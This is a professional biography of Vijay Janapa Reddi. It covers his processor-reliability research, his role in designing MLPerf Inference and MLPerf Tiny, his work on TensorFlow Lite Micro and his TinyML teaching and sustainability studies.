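# Vijay Janapa Reddi: a professional biography

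## Who is Vijay Janapa Reddi, and what did he work on before machine learning?

Vijay Janapa Reddi is a computer architect and the Gordon McKay Professor of Electrical and Computer Engineering at Harvard University. He is also a vice president of MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that compares the performance of AI hardware and software, and he founded an open textbook on machine learning systems. Before he turned to machine learning, he worked for about fifteen years on the processors in servers and phones, and much of that work concerned the energy they waste.

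Computer architecture is the design of processors and of the interface between hardware and software. Machine learning systems are the hardware, software and data pipelines needed to train and run a machine learning model. Inference means running a trained model on new inputs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and measuring rules for comparing systems. MLPerf, begun in 2018, is a family of benchmarks for the speed and energy use of machine learning systems. MLCommons runs MLPerf and also produces datasets and AI safety benchmarks.

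Edge computing takes place on or near the device that collects the data, such as a phone, drone or sensor, instead of in a distant data center. TinyML is machine learning on microcontrollers, which are small, cheap chips that typically draw milliwatts of power. The hosts of the Computer Architecture Podcast say in *Architecture 2.0 and AI for Computer Systems Design* that such devices have hundreds of kilobytes of memory.

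### Intel and Pin, 2003–2006

Janapa Reddi earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering at Santa Clara University in 2003 and a master's in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Colorado, Boulder, in 2006. He was also a research intern at Intel from April 2003 to December 2006, according to his CV (Janapa Reddi, 2018). There he worked on Pin, a tool that shows what a program does while it runs. He was the eighth of nine authors on the main Pin paper, which the team presented in June 2005 at PLDI, a leading conference on programming languages.

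Pin instruments programs, which means it adds measuring code to them. Programmers can do this by hand if they have the source code, but often they have only the machine code, which is all Pin needs. Pin copies each short stretch of machine code just before the processor reaches it, adds the extra instructions to the copy, and runs the copy instead of the original.

To count the instructions a program executes, an engineer can write a small routine that adds one to a counter and have Pin insert a call to it before every instruction. A loop of five instructions that repeats a thousand times then adds 5,000 to the count. It is faster to insert one call per pass through the loop and add five each time. Either way, the program runs more slowly than it would without Pin but computes the same result. A different routine can record every memory address the program uses, which helps an architect design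 a memory cache.

Janapa Reddi wrote his master's thesis on putting tools that copy and rewrite code to practical use. These tools normally repeat the copying and rewriting on every run, which takes time. In 2007 he and three co-authors, including Michael D. Smith of Harvard, proposed saving the rewritten code so that later runs and other applications could reuse it.

In 2015 SIGPLAN, the programming languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery, gave Janapa Reddi and his co-authors its Most Influential PLDI Paper award. The award must have been for Pin, his only PLDI paper by then. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, updated in May 2026, Janapa Reddi also lists SIGPLAN's 2020 Programming Languages Software Award, without naming the software. It was almost certainly Pin again, since that is the best-known programming tool among his publications.

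Another paper from 2005 was closer to the work he did next. With Qiang Wu, Margaret Martonosi and others, he described a compiler that works while a program is running and controls the processor's energy use and speed. The paper won the best paper award at MICRO, one of the main computer architecture conferences.

### The Harvard thesis: running chips with less slack

Janapa Reddi completed his doctorate in computer science at Harvard in March 2010 with a thesis titled "Software-Assisted Hardware Reliability". Smith lists him among his graduates in Harvard University's *Current and Former Students*. The Harvard Architecture, Circuits, and Compilers Group, where David Brooks and Gu-Yeon Wei work, also lists him in its *Past Students*. Smith, Brooks and Wei regularly co-authored his papers on the thesis topic, so they probably supervised him jointly, though neither list states who formally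 advised the thesis.

The thesis is about the supply voltage inside a chip. To save power, a modern processor switches off the parts it is not using, so the current it draws can rise and fall very quickly. In a typical case, the processor stalls while it waits for data from memory. When the data arrives, many waiting instructions start at once and the current jumps. The wiring that delivers power to the chip has inductance, which opposes changes in current, so the voltage dips. The dip is deeper when the current rises faster, following V = L × dI/dt, where L is the inductance and dI/dt is the rate at which the current changes.

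Transistors switch more slowly at lower voltage. Each step of a processor's calculation has to finish before the next clock tick. If the voltage falls too far, a step finishes late and the chip may store a wrong value. Engineers add a safety margin by setting the clock slow enough for the chip to work correctly even during the worst voltage dip they expect.

That margin slows the chip. In a 2009 paper, *Voltage Emergency Prediction*, Janapa Reddi, Gupta and colleagues cite an analysis of IBM's POWER6 processor that put the necessary margin at nearly 20% of the supply voltage, or about 200 millivolts out of 1.1 volts. They also cite a finding that a margin 10% smaller would allow a clock about 15% faster. Their own circuit simulations suggested that the loss of speed would grow as transistors shrank. Each 1% of voltage margin reduced clock speed by about 1.2% in the 45-nanometer generation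 of chips and by about 2.8% in the 16-nanometer generation. Yet the worst voltage dips are rare, so most of the time the chip runs slower than it needs to.

Other researchers had proposed putting a voltage sensor on the chip and slowing the processor whenever the voltage came near the limit. Janapa Reddi and colleagues showed why this was hard. If the sensor tripped only close to the limit, a delay of two clock cycles made half of the warnings come too late. If it tripped earlier, between 58% and 77% of the warnings were false alarms even with a perfect sensor, and each false alarm slowed the program unnecessarily.

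Their alternative was to predict voltage dips from the program's behavior, since programs repeat themselves and so do the dips they cause. The proposed hardware keeps a short running history of recent branches (the points where a program chooses between paths) and of events such as cache misses. The first time a dangerous dip occurs, the processor returns to a saved state from before the error, which takes about 100 cycles, and stores the history that led up to the dip. When the same history recurs, the processor slows down briefly before the voltage can fall. Storing one pattern of 32 events takes 16 bytes.

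The history matters because no single event reliably causes a dip. In one loop of the GCC compiler, a wrongly predicted branch was harmless when the program reached it by one path but always caused a dangerous dip when the program reached it by another. Predictions based on only the latest event were correct 13% of the time, compared with 99% for predictions based on 64 events.

The team tested the idea on a simulated single-core processor with a standard set of test programs. The predictions were 90% accurate sixteen cycles ahead, which left enough time to slow down. The worst dip on the simulated chip was 13%, but the predictor let it run with a margin of 4%. Performance rose by up to 13.5%, compared with 14.2% for a perfect predictor. A version that would need less hardware gained 11.1%. The team left multicore processors for later work, although these were already common. The paper won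 the best paper award at HPCA, another of the field's main conferences.

So far the whole method was in hardware, which has to step in every time a dip threatens. The software in the thesis's title first appears in *Eliminating Voltage Emergencies via Software-Guided Code Transformations*, a September 2010 paper by Janapa Reddi, Campanoni and colleagues. In their tests, fewer than 100 instructions per program, on average, accounted for several hundred thousand dangerous dips, so it made sense to repair those few places once.

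In this scheme the hardware still detects a dip and restores the saved state. It then passes a record of recent events to a software layer, which identifies the instruction that caused the dip, and a compiler rearranges the code around that instruction while the program is running. In one of the paper's examples, instructions that depend on the result of a slow division have to wait for it, and then all start together. The compiler moves instructions that depend on one another close together, so that they have to run one after the other and the current rises more gradually. Inserting instructions that do nothing is simpler but worked poorly, because modern processors discard them early, and dummy calculations that can't be discarded waste time.

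The rearranged code removed 60% of the dangerous dips with little overhead, again in simulation. The central idea of the thesis is to divide the work between hardware, which guarantees a correct result the first time something goes wrong, and software, which makes the same fault rarer afterward. In the abstract for a talk, *Software-Assisted Hardware Reliability* (Microsoft Research, 2010), Janapa Reddi argued that guaranteeing correctness with circuits alone was becoming too expensive, and that the shared approach would cost less for mass-market processors.

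He then extended the work to production processors, and in a paper at MICRO in December 2010, he and his co-authors studied voltage noise in these chips and reduced it by scheduling software threads. In 2013 he and Meeta Gupta published a short book on designing processors to withstand voltage variation. In 2015 he and his five co-authors on the 2009 paper received a US patent on avoiding dangerous voltage dips.

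### Web search on low-power processors, and a year at AMD

Janapa Reddi spent the spring of 2009 as an intern at Microsoft Research. With Benjamin Lee, Trishul Chilimbi and Kushagra Vaid, he studied whether data centers could run web search on the kind of processor found in small portable computers. They ran a commercial search engine on two Intel chips, the server-class Xeon and the much smaller Atom, and compared speed and power use. The Atom did more searching per watt, but it had less spare capacity, so it was worse at answering difficult queries on time and absorbing sudden rises in traffic. In a paper they presented in June 2010, they called this "the price of efficiency" and proposed ways to reduce it.

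Between June and October 2010, Janapa Reddi gave talks on the study at eight companies, including Amazon, Google, Facebook and Intel. He worked at the chipmaker AMD as a senior design engineer from July 2010 to July 2011.

### The University of Texas at Austin, 2011–2018

Janapa Reddi became an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin in August 2011 and an associate professor in August 2017. He continued his research on voltage margins there. With his student Jingwen Leng, he measured how far the voltage of graphics processors could safely fall. With another student, Yazhou Zu, he studied how to schedule work on IBM's POWER7+ to benefit from smaller margins.

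His main new subject was mobile phones. By his own count, only one of the 157 papers at the four leading architecture conferences in 2010 was about mobile computing. He counted by titles and session names, so he would have missed general techniques that also suit phones, but researchers had clearly neglected the subject. He and his student Yuhao Zhu worked on several layers of the problem of making phones load web pages quickly while using less energy.

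The first layer was the choice of processor core. Many phone chips combine large, fast cores with small ones that use less energy. In a 2013 paper, Zhu and Janapa Reddi predicted how long a web page would take to load and how much energy it would need, then picked the core and clock speed accordingly. A simple page can run on a small core without the user noticing. WebCore, from 2014, was a processor design that kept the flexibility of a general-purpose core but added support for the work that browsers do most. GreenWeb, from 2016, extended web languages so that developers could state how quickly a page had to respond to a tap or a scroll, and the phone could save energy whenever it had time to spare.

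Funding for this work was slow to arrive. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) rejected Janapa Reddi's proposals for its CAREER award, a prestigious grant for new faculty, three times, the last two in 2014 and 2015. He turned the experience into a talk for a workshop in Hawaii in December 2015. In *Workshop on Negative Outcomes, Post-mortems, and Experiences*, Kanev (2015) had invited researchers to present failed projects, which usually go unpublished.

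In his talk *End of the Road for My CAREER*, Janapa Reddi set the reviewers' praise beside their objections. One reviewer wrote that industry was already "taking care of this". Another thought that slow browsing was mainly a network problem, and a third that the display used most of a phone's power. Janapa Reddi labeled the network objection "Living in the Past" and answered both it and the display objection with his own group's papers on phone processors. The foundation's program director had noticed that reviewers from industry rated the proposals higher each time, and asked whether Janapa Reddi was making the case better for industry or whether industry simply thought the problem more important. Six months after the talk, the foundation funded the work with an ordinary grant of $400,000 for energy-efficient mobile web computing, which ran from June 2016 to May 2019.

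Two other projects from these years gave researchers measurement tools. GPUWattch (2013), a model he built with Leng and others, estimates how much power the parts of a graphics processor use. MAVBench (2018), which he built with his students, combines a flight simulator with typical drone tasks to show how the onboard computer affects a small drone's flight time and energy use.

Most of the honors he received in Texas marked stages of his career, and he doesn't link any of them to a particular paper. He won the Intel Early Career Award in 2013, his second year as an assistant professor, when Intel was also funding his research on reliability and mobile computing. In 2016, six years after his doctorate, he received the Young Computer Architect Award from the computer architecture committee of the IEEE, a professional association for engineers. The National Academy of Engineering also made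 him a Gilbreth Lecturer that year, and in February he spoke at an academy event in California on the next generation of mobile devices. Zhu's thesis won the field's outstanding dissertation award in 2018, by which time Zhu was an assistant professor at the University of Rochester.

He moved into machine learning gradually. In 2015 the NSF gave him and Sek Chai of the research institute SRI almost $500,000 to study using deep learning to make computers more resilient to errors. By 2018 he and his students were writing about object detection and about the trade-off between accuracy and delay in machine learning services. That October he gave a talk on the thinking behind MLPerf at Samsung's research center in Austin, and in January 2019 he returned to Harvard as an associate professor.

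## What part did he play in MLPerf and MLCommons?

Janapa Reddi helped lead the design of MLPerf Inference, the MLPerf benchmark for running trained models, and is the first author of the paper that describes it. He joined the project in 2018, before he left Texas, and he has been a vice president of MLCommons since its first year.

### Dozens of chips and no common test

In the late 2010s, dozens of companies were designing chips for machine learning, and their customers had no agreed way to compare them. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) counted at least 40 such companies in *Setting the standard for Machine Learning*, an interview with Janapa Reddi from about June 2019. A few months later, *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Janapa Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) cited estimates of more than 100 companies working on inference chips and about 20 on training chips.

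Many companies quoted their chips' speed on ResNet-50, a standard model that sorts photographs into categories. But engineers used several slightly different versions of ResNet-50, so most of the figures weren't comparable. A chip could also look fast because it was running a less accurate model. Image classifiers of the time ranged from 55% to 83% accuracy, and the computation they needed varied by a factor of 50. A few percentage points of accuracy could change the computation five- to tenfold.

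The computer industry had faced a similar problem with ordinary processors, and in 1988 it formed the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), whose members agree on a common set of test programs. Janapa Reddi told Harvard SEAS that machine learning needed the same kind of consortium, in which companies would contribute what they knew about real-world use.

Engineers and researchers from Baidu, Google, Harvard, Stanford and Berkeley held the first meetings about MLPerf in February 2018, according to the timeline in MLCommons' *Our Five Key Principles*. Peter Mattson and two Google colleagues recalled in Google's *From MLPerf to MLCommons* (2020) that "everyone had doubts", because industry standards are hard to create and machine learning was poorly understood. The group launched its first benchmark, MLPerf Training, on May 2. It published the first results in December, with entries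 from Google, Intel and Nvidia.

Janapa Reddi may not have been at the February meetings, since he was then at the University of Texas, which isn't among the five institutions. Harvard's early role more likely came through David Brooks and Gu-Yeon Wei, who had collaborated with him during his doctoral years, also contributed to MLPerf, and were already at Harvard. He could also have come to the project through Google, where he was a visiting researcher with a chip team in 2017–2018. He lists himself in his CV as co-chair of MLPerf Inference from 2018 to 2020, which fits with his talk at Samsung in October 2018.

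### How MLPerf Inference works

MLPerf Inference tests a system's hardware and software together. The organizers supply a reference model, the test data, a program that sends the queries and a script that checks the answers. The company that enters supplies the system that answers the queries, and it may rewrite the model's code to suit its chip.

The first version had five models. Two classified images, two located objects in images, and one translated English into German. Most entries had to come within 1% of the reference model's accuracy. For example, ResNet-50 classifies 76.46% of the test images correctly, so an entry had to reach at least 75.70%.

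This rule matters because a chip usually runs faster if it stores the model's numbers less precisely, in 8 bits instead of 32, but the model loses some accuracy. MobileNet, a small model for phones, lost so much accuracy that the organizers retrained it to work with 8-bit numbers, supplied the 8-bit version and allowed a 2% loss.

LoadGen, short for load generator, sends the queries and times the answers. It is separate from the company's own code, so a company can't choose a flattering way to measure its speed. LoadGen checks accuracy in one run, over the whole data set, and speed in another. It sends queries in four patterns, called scenarios, which the organizers chose after surveying customers and vendors. The table is based on the description by Janapa Reddi and colleagues. Latency is the delay between a query and its answer.

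| Scenario | How queries arrive | Typical use | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stream | One at a time, each after the previous answer | Autocomplete on a phone | Latency that 90% of answers stay within |
| Multistream | A group of images at fixed intervals of 50 to 100 milliseconds | Driver assistance with several cameras | Largest group the system can keep up with |
| Server | One at a time, at random moments | A translation website | Queries per second within a latency limit |
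| Offline | All at once | Sorting a photo collection | Images or sentences per second |

In the server scenario, queries arrived independently of one another at a fixed average rate, following a Poisson distribution. With ResNet-50, the system had to answer within 15 milliseconds, and at most 1% of answers could be late. The limits for the other models ranged from 10 milliseconds for MobileNet to 250 for translation, where up to 3% of answers could be late.

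A hypothetical example shows why the limit matters. Suppose a chip can classify 32 images together in 10 milliseconds, or 8 images in 3.2 milliseconds. The larger batch is more efficient, so in the offline scenario, where all the images are already waiting, the chip uses it and classifies 3,200 images a second.

Now suppose LoadGen sends 2,000 queries a second, or one every 0.5 milliseconds on average. If the chip waits for a batch of 32, the first image waits about 15.5 milliseconds for the other 31, which exceeds the 15-millisecond limit before the chip starts work. With batches of 8, the first image waits about 3.5 milliseconds and the chip needs another 3.2, so the answer takes 6.7 milliseconds. The remaining 8.3 milliseconds leave room for sudden bursts of queries.

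A run has at least 270,336 queries, so it lasts about 135 seconds at 2,000 queries a second, and no more than 2,703 answers may be late. If 200 answers are late at that rate and 4,000 are late at 2,300 queries a second, the chip passes at the first rate and fails at the second. If the highest rate at which it passes is 2,200, its server score is 31% below its offline score. The first version's rules required five server runs and counted the lowest result.

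The organizers calculated the number of queries with the formula that pollsters use for the size of a sample:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / m²

Here p is the share of answers that must arrive on time, 0.99, and m is the margin of error, which they set at 0.0005. For 99% confidence, z is about 2.576. The result is 262,742, which they rounded up to a multiple of 8,192.

Companies can enter a closed division, an open division or both. In the closed division, they must use equivalent models with the same data and accuracy targets, and may not retrain them, so readers can compare the results. In the open division, they may change the model, retrain it and choose a different accuracy target if they document the changes. Readers generally can't compare open results with one another or with closed ones. Every entry must also state whether customers can already buy or rent the system.

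### The first round, in 2019

Fourteen organizations submitted more than 600 results in October 2019, and MLPerf published the round's results on November 6. The organizers accepted 595 results, 166 in the closed division and 429 in the open one. The fastest system was about 10,000 times as fast as the slowest, because the entries ranged from small embedded devices to data-center machines.

Reviewers found about 40 problems in roughly 180 closed-division entries. Some systems had missed the accuracy target or the latency limit, and some companies had misread the rules. Software caught many of the problems, so only about three engineers had to check the entries by hand.

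The results supported the decision to test several scenarios. Janapa Reddi and colleagues compared 11 systems and found that all were slower in the server scenario than offline. The loss in speed was 39% to 55% for translation, 3% to 35% for ResNet-50, and less than 10% on average for MobileNet. An offline score is therefore a poor guide to how well a chip would run a website, and the loss on one model doesn't reliably predict the loss on another.

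They also found that the number of operations a model needs, a common measure of its difficulty, can be a poor guide to how fast it runs. The larger of the two object-detection models needs 175 times as many operations per image as the smaller one, but systems ran it only 50 to 60 times more slowly.

The MLPerf Inference paper appeared in 2020 at the International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA). According to Janapa Reddi's CV, ISCA selected it in 2023 for the ISCA@50 retrospective, a collection of notable papers from the preceding 25 years. Its selection after only three years shows that computer architects quickly came to regard it as important.

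### The benchmark in 2026, and its critics

MLPerf Inference has lasted so far. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) reported a record 27 participants in the September 2025 round. In April 2026, version 6.0 added the benchmark's first video models and its first models that combine text with images.

The latest round, version 6.1, followed in September 2026. A cluster of 512 AMD chips had the best offline and server results on DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Nvidia led among systems with 8 and 72 chips on GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI.

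MLCommons has also started a separate benchmark for AI agents, MLPerf Endpoints. When NVIDIA (2026) announced its results in November, it explained that agents are harder to serve than simple chatbots because their conversations grow as they work and mix reasoning with calls to other software. Janapa Reddi's term as co-chair of MLPerf Inference ended in 2020, so others have led most of this growth.

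The main criticism of MLPerf is that companies tune their systems for the tests and choose which tests to enter. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) complained that in the April 2026 round Nvidia, AMD and Intel used different configurations, models and scenarios, and that each presented the numbers that suited it. Kim wrote in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that only Nvidia entered every test. Google didn't enter its newest chip, and AMD skipped DeepSeek-R1.

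The organizers had answered both parts of this criticism in the 2019 paper. They permit tuning because companies also tune the systems they use in practice, but they ban tricks that work only on the benchmark. For instance, a system may not exploit LoadGen's predictable sequence of queries, and reviewers can change the sequence to see whether the speed drops. Nor may it store answers for reuse, which reviewers check by comparing its speed on repeated queries with its speed on new ones.

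The ban on storing answers makes the test less realistic. Google Translate, for example, doesn't retranslate "I love you" each time someone enters it. But the benefit of stored answers varies so much between applications that the organizers saw no fair way to include it.

MLPerf Inference lets companies choose their tests because many machine learning chips are specialized. SPEC requires results for its whole set of processor tests, which makes sense for a chip that has to run any program. But a chip for cameras may never need to translate a sentence. For the same reason, MLPerf Inference has no overall score. Janapa Reddi and colleagues argued that any weighting of the tasks would be highly subjective.

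This defense works well for a small company with a vision chip, but less well for AMD and Google, whose data-center chips run many kinds of models. If one of them skips a test, outsiders can't tell whether its chip is slow or its engineers were busy. AMD told Kim that it intended to submit DeepSeek-R1 results, and in the next round it did so and came first, so the missing result in April was a poor guide to the chip's ability.

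### Measuring energy

MLPerf Power extends the benchmarks from speed to energy efficiency, a subject Janapa Reddi had studied since his first papers. In 2025 Arya Tschand, David Kanter, Janapa Reddi and others presented the method at HPCA. It sets rules for measuring the power a system draws while running an MLPerf test. The systems range from sensors that use microwatts to data centers that use megawatts. The team collected 1,841 measurements from 60 systems and found trade-offs between speed, complexity and energy efficiency across that range.

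### MLCommons and his offices there

By late 2020 companies had submitted more than 2,000 results to the MLPerf benchmarks. Janapa Reddi had said in his 2019 interview that MLPerf also hoped to create data sets, and that speech research needed ones at least 10 to 100 times larger. The group began work on a public collection of recorded speech, the People's Speech, in January 2020, and by September it had 80,000 hours. MLCommons took over both the benchmarks and the data sets.

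In his CV, Janapa Reddi lists himself as vice president, board member and research co-chair of MLCommons, and dates all three positions to 2019. But the organization was formed in 2020, according to MLCommons' *History*, and launched publicly on December 3 that year. The 2019 date probably refers to his work for MLPerf or to preparations for the new organization.

Tax filings in ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association* list him as a vice president with no pay every year from 2020 to 2024. Over those years the organization's annual revenue grew from $1.4 million to $7.8 million. He still listed all three offices as current in May 2026.

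According to his CV, he also "co-founded" MLCommons, while his OECD profile, *Vijay Janapa Reddi*, describes him as a "founding member". "Founding member" is a weaker claim than it seems, because MLCommons also used the term for organizations that joined at the start. The chip company Kalray (2020), for example, announced on launch day that it had joined as a founding member.

On an older version of its *Leadership* page, MLCommons calls Mattson a co-founder and Kanter a founder but doesn't use either word for Janapa Reddi. It identified him as a member of its founding board in a June 2021 announcement, *MLCommons Appoints New Board Members for 2021*, so "founding board member" is the safest description. He was the only founding director from a university. The others came from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia, companies with a stake in the results.

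### Who else built it

Mattson, who led work on machine learning metrics at Google, was general chair of MLPerf and became president of MLCommons. Kanter was its first executive director. By 2024 Rebecca Weiss had taken over that post and Kanter was head of MLPerf.

Carole-Jean Wu of Facebook, now Meta, also co-chaired MLPerf Inference, and the tax filings list her as the other vice president of MLCommons. Christine Cheng represented Intel on the founding board. When Cheng left the board in 2021, Kanter thanked her for her work on MLPerf Inference "from starting the benchmark" to its latest round, which suggests that she was involved at least as early as Janapa Reddi.

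The order of names on the 2019 paper also suggests who led the work. Janapa Reddi comes first, followed by Cheng, Kanter, Mattson, Guenther Schmuelling and Wu in alphabetical order, and then by a much longer, separately alphabetized list of contributors. The first six were probably the leaders. In his CV, Janapa Reddi claims only to be a "co-architect" of the benchmark. More than 200 engineers and researchers from over 30 organizations contributed to it.

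## What has he done for TinyML and for teaching?

Janapa Reddi worked on TensorFlow Lite Micro, Google's software for running models on microcontrollers, and helped design MLPerf Tiny, the benchmark for such chips. He also used microcontrollers to teach machine learning online because they cost only a few dollars. The notes from his Harvard course on TinyML grew into a textbook that now covers machine learning systems of every size.

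### Fitting a model into a microcontroller

A microcontroller has two kinds of memory. Flash keeps its contents when the power is off, so it usually holds the program and the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. RAM holds the data the chip is working on. The Arduino board that Janapa Reddi chose for his online courses has 1 MB of flash and 256 KB of RAM. For comparison, *Widening Access to Applied Machine Learning with TinyML* (Janapa Reddi, Plancher and colleagues, 2021) lists a phone with 4 GB of working memory and a data-center chip with 16 GB.

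Training normally produces 32-bit parameters, which take 4 bytes each. Engineers can shrink a model by quantizing it, which means storing each parameter as an 8-bit whole number that takes 1 byte. For example, if all the parameters lie between −1 and 1, engineers can multiply each one by 127 and round the result. A parameter of 0.3 becomes 38, which stands for 38/127, or about 0.299.

The table shows the memory needed before and after quantization. The keyword model, which recognizes a few spoken words, comes from *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Janapa Reddi and colleagues, 2021).

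| What the chip stores | Numbers | At 32 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword model | 38,600 | 154 KB | 39 KB |
| Hypothetical larger model | 500,000 | 2 MB | 500 KB |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 102 MB | 26 MB |
| One color image, 96 by 96 pixels | 27,648 | 111 KB | 28 KB |

The keyword model fits in the Arduino's flash with or without quantization, but many chips have less flash. The hypothetical model fits only after quantization, and then takes up half the flash. ResNet-50 is far too large to fit.

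RAM is often the tighter limit. At 32 bits, the image alone would take more than 40% of the RAM, and the model also needs space for the results of each layer. In the team's experiments, quantization lowered the keyword model's accuracy only slightly, from 92.2% to 91.6%.

### TensorFlow Lite Micro

Many microcontrollers also lack an operating system, a file system and a way to allocate memory while a program runs. They differ so much that engineers used to write separate software for each kind of chip, as David, Duke and colleagues (2020) explain in *TensorFlow Lite Micro*. Google started the TensorFlow Lite Micro project in 2018 to give engineers one framework for all these chips, according to *EdgeMark* (2025), a comparison of such tools.

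A developer trains a model on a larger computer, converts it to a compact file and builds the file into the device's program. The developer also lists the operations the model uses, so that the device carries only the code it needs. The program sets aside one fixed block of memory, called the arena. An interpreter reads the model and runs its operations in order. It divides up the arena before the first run and takes no more memory afterward. This prevents a device that runs for months from failing because its free memory has broken into pieces too small to use.

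The interpreter also plans how to reuse memory. Suppose one layer turns 10 KB of input into 20 KB of results, and the next layer turns those into 8 KB. Storing all three would take 38 KB. But the second layer doesn't use the original input, so its 8 KB of results can overwrite that input, and 30 KB is enough.

The team used an interpreter, which lets developers update a model without replacing the whole program. Models translated directly into machine code can run faster, but the interpreter slowed them only slightly. On an ordinary Arm processor, it added less than 0.1% to the running time of a model that detects people in images, and 3% to 4% for a much smaller model that listens for "OK Google".

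Chipmakers can replace the standard code for any operation with a version tuned to their hardware. Arm's version cut the time to detect a person from about 0.2 seconds to 0.05. *EdgeMark* credits this flexibility for the framework's wide acceptance among researchers and developers.

The paper's 13 authors are listed almost alphabetically, so Janapa Reddi's position as fourth does not indicate his share of the work. According to his CV, he was a visiting researcher with Google's TensorFlow group in 2020–2021, so he probably joined a project that was already under way.

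### MLPerf Tiny

The models in MLPerf Inference were far too large for microcontrollers, so MLPerf needed a separate benchmark for these devices. Janapa Reddi co-chaired the work on it in 2019–2020. He set out the plan in *Benchmarking TinyML Systems* (2020) with Colby Banbury of Harvard and a working group from more than 30 organizations. More than 50 organizations had contributed by the time the benchmark appeared in 2021. Banbury is the first author of the paper on the benchmark, and Janapa Reddi is the second.

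The first version had four tasks:

| Task | What the model does | Size of model file | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotting | Recognizes ten spoken words | 52.5 KB | 90% |
| Visual wake words | Detects whether a person is in view | 325 KB | 80% |
| Image classification | Sorts tiny photos into ten categories | 96 KB | 85% |
| Anomaly detection | Notices unusual sounds from a machine | 270 KB | 0.85 AUC |

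AUC, the measure for anomaly detection, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen abnormal sound as stranger than a randomly chosen normal one.

MLPerf Tiny measures accuracy, speed and, optionally, energy. The speed score is the median of five trials, each with the chip running the model repeatedly for at least 10 seconds. The energy score is in microjoules per inference. A microcontroller has no room for the full test program, so a PC sends it the inputs over a cable. A separate instrument supplies and measures the microcontroller's power.

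Energy matters because many of these devices have to listen or watch all the time. Banbury and colleagues noted that a steady drain of 100 milliamps would empty a typical phone battery in a day.

The systems in the first round, in June 2021, ranged in power use from microwatts to watts. The scores leave out some of the work a real device does, such as turning raw sound into the frequency data that the keyword model takes as input. The team judged this work a small part of the total but planned to include it later. A 2025 survey by other researchers, *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning*, describes the benchmark as widely adopted.

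### The edX courses

While in Texas, Janapa Reddi contributed to a hands-on computer science program for Austin's public schools. At Harvard he began teaching a much larger audience through edX, an online course platform founded by Harvard and MIT. He made the TinyML courses with Brian Plancher of Harvard, Laurence Moroney and Pete Warden of Google, and many others. Warden had also worked on TensorFlow Lite Micro.

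The first three courses opened between October 2020 and March 2021. *Fundamentals of TinyML* introduces machine learning and embedded devices, and *Applications of TinyML* covers uses such as keyword spotting. In *Deploying TinyML*, students run their own models on a microcontroller. The team planned an optional fourth course on managing thousands of devices.

Only the third course needs hardware. The team worked with Arduino to design a $49.99 kit containing the board, a camera, a connecting board and a cable. For one project, students record 30 to 40 samples of a word in their own language, train a model on them with Google's free online tools, and test it on the board. Janapa Reddi and colleagues acknowledged that the kit costs more than a week's average income in some countries, and that shipping can double the price.

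The courses also cover ethics, using material the team developed with a Harvard philosopher. In one exercise, students decide whether a voice-activated device should risk missing its keyword or risk recording people who never said it. Nearly all chose to avoid unwanted recordings. In another exercise, they play specially made static that a model misidentifies as the word "yes".

By June 2021 the three courses had 43,000 enrollments, and about 1,000 new students were enrolling each week. It is unclear whether someone who took all three courses counts once or three times. Completion rates were 59% for the first course, 55% for the second and 44% for the third, counting only learners who had paid for a certificate. The team compared these rates with the usual 5% to 15% for online courses and concluded that its own were "faring well".

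That comparison is too favorable, because people who pay are more likely to finish. Free learners outnumbered paying ones by more than ten to one, so fewer than about 3,900 enrollments were paid. Even at the highest completion rate, those would produce at most 2,300 completions, or about 5% of all enrollments. Some free learners may also have worked through all the material, and many people had only just started.

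Janapa Reddi now says in his CV that the certificate program has "reached" more than 100,000 learners. He doesn't say whether they enrolled or finished, but the number almost certainly counts enrollments. At 1,000 a week, enrollments would have passed 100,000 in 2022, while completions were far too few to reach that number. According to the author note in a retailer's listing for his textbook, the courses "trained" 100,000 people, but the known figures don't support that.

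He lists two 2021 honors for the courses. CogX, a technology festival, named the series the best course in AI, and the course directory Class Central included *Deploying TinyML* among its 100 most popular free online courses.

### TinyML4D and the research community

In 2021 Janapa Reddi's group and the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste, Italy, set up the TinyML for Developing Countries (TinyML4D) network. Marco Zennaro of ICTP is one of its main organizers. The network gives universities teaching materials, mentoring and hardware kits, and holds an annual workshop called SciTinyML.

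Twenty universities in Latin America, Africa and Asia joined in the first year, and a second group brought the total to more than 40 in 2022, according to the project history in the *About* section of Machine Learning Systems. Regional workshops followed in Morocco, Colombia and Malawi. Students from more than 20 countries have shown their projects at monthly online meetings. These are the organizers' own figures, and they measure participation rather than how much the students learned.

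Janapa Reddi was general chair of the TinyML research symposium in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Since 2024 he has been on the board of the EDGE AI Foundation, an industry and research group formerly called the tinyML Foundation. The group had been a partner in the edX courses.

### Do tiny devices help the environment?

*Is TinyML Sustainable?* (Prakash, Stewart and colleagues, 2023), on which Janapa Reddi is the last author, compares the emissions from making billions of TinyML devices with the emissions the devices could save. Supporters often say that TinyML can reduce emissions, for example by switching off heating and lights in empty rooms.

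They found that making and using one microcontroller emits about 390 grams of carbon dioxide, as much as driving a gasoline car for 1.6 kilometers. The rest of the device accounts for more emissions, especially the battery and sensors. A complete TinyML device causes between one thirty-eighth and one fifth of an Apple Watch's emissions.

As a worst case, the team assumed that all 250 billion microcontrollers in the world were in TinyML devices of the most polluting kind. At about 7 kilograms each, the devices would cause 1,765 million metric tons of emissions. If they cut emissions from homes by 20% over a three-year life, they would save 1,181 million tons, or 67% of what they caused. To offset the rest, they would have to cut emissions in all other sectors by 0.6% on average.

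The low 0.6% figure depends on an assumed 20% cut in homes, which the team took from studies of smart controls in individual buildings. Without that assumption, the devices would have to cut emissions across all sectors by about 1.8%. If the devices lasted only one year, the 0.6% would rise to 4.1%.

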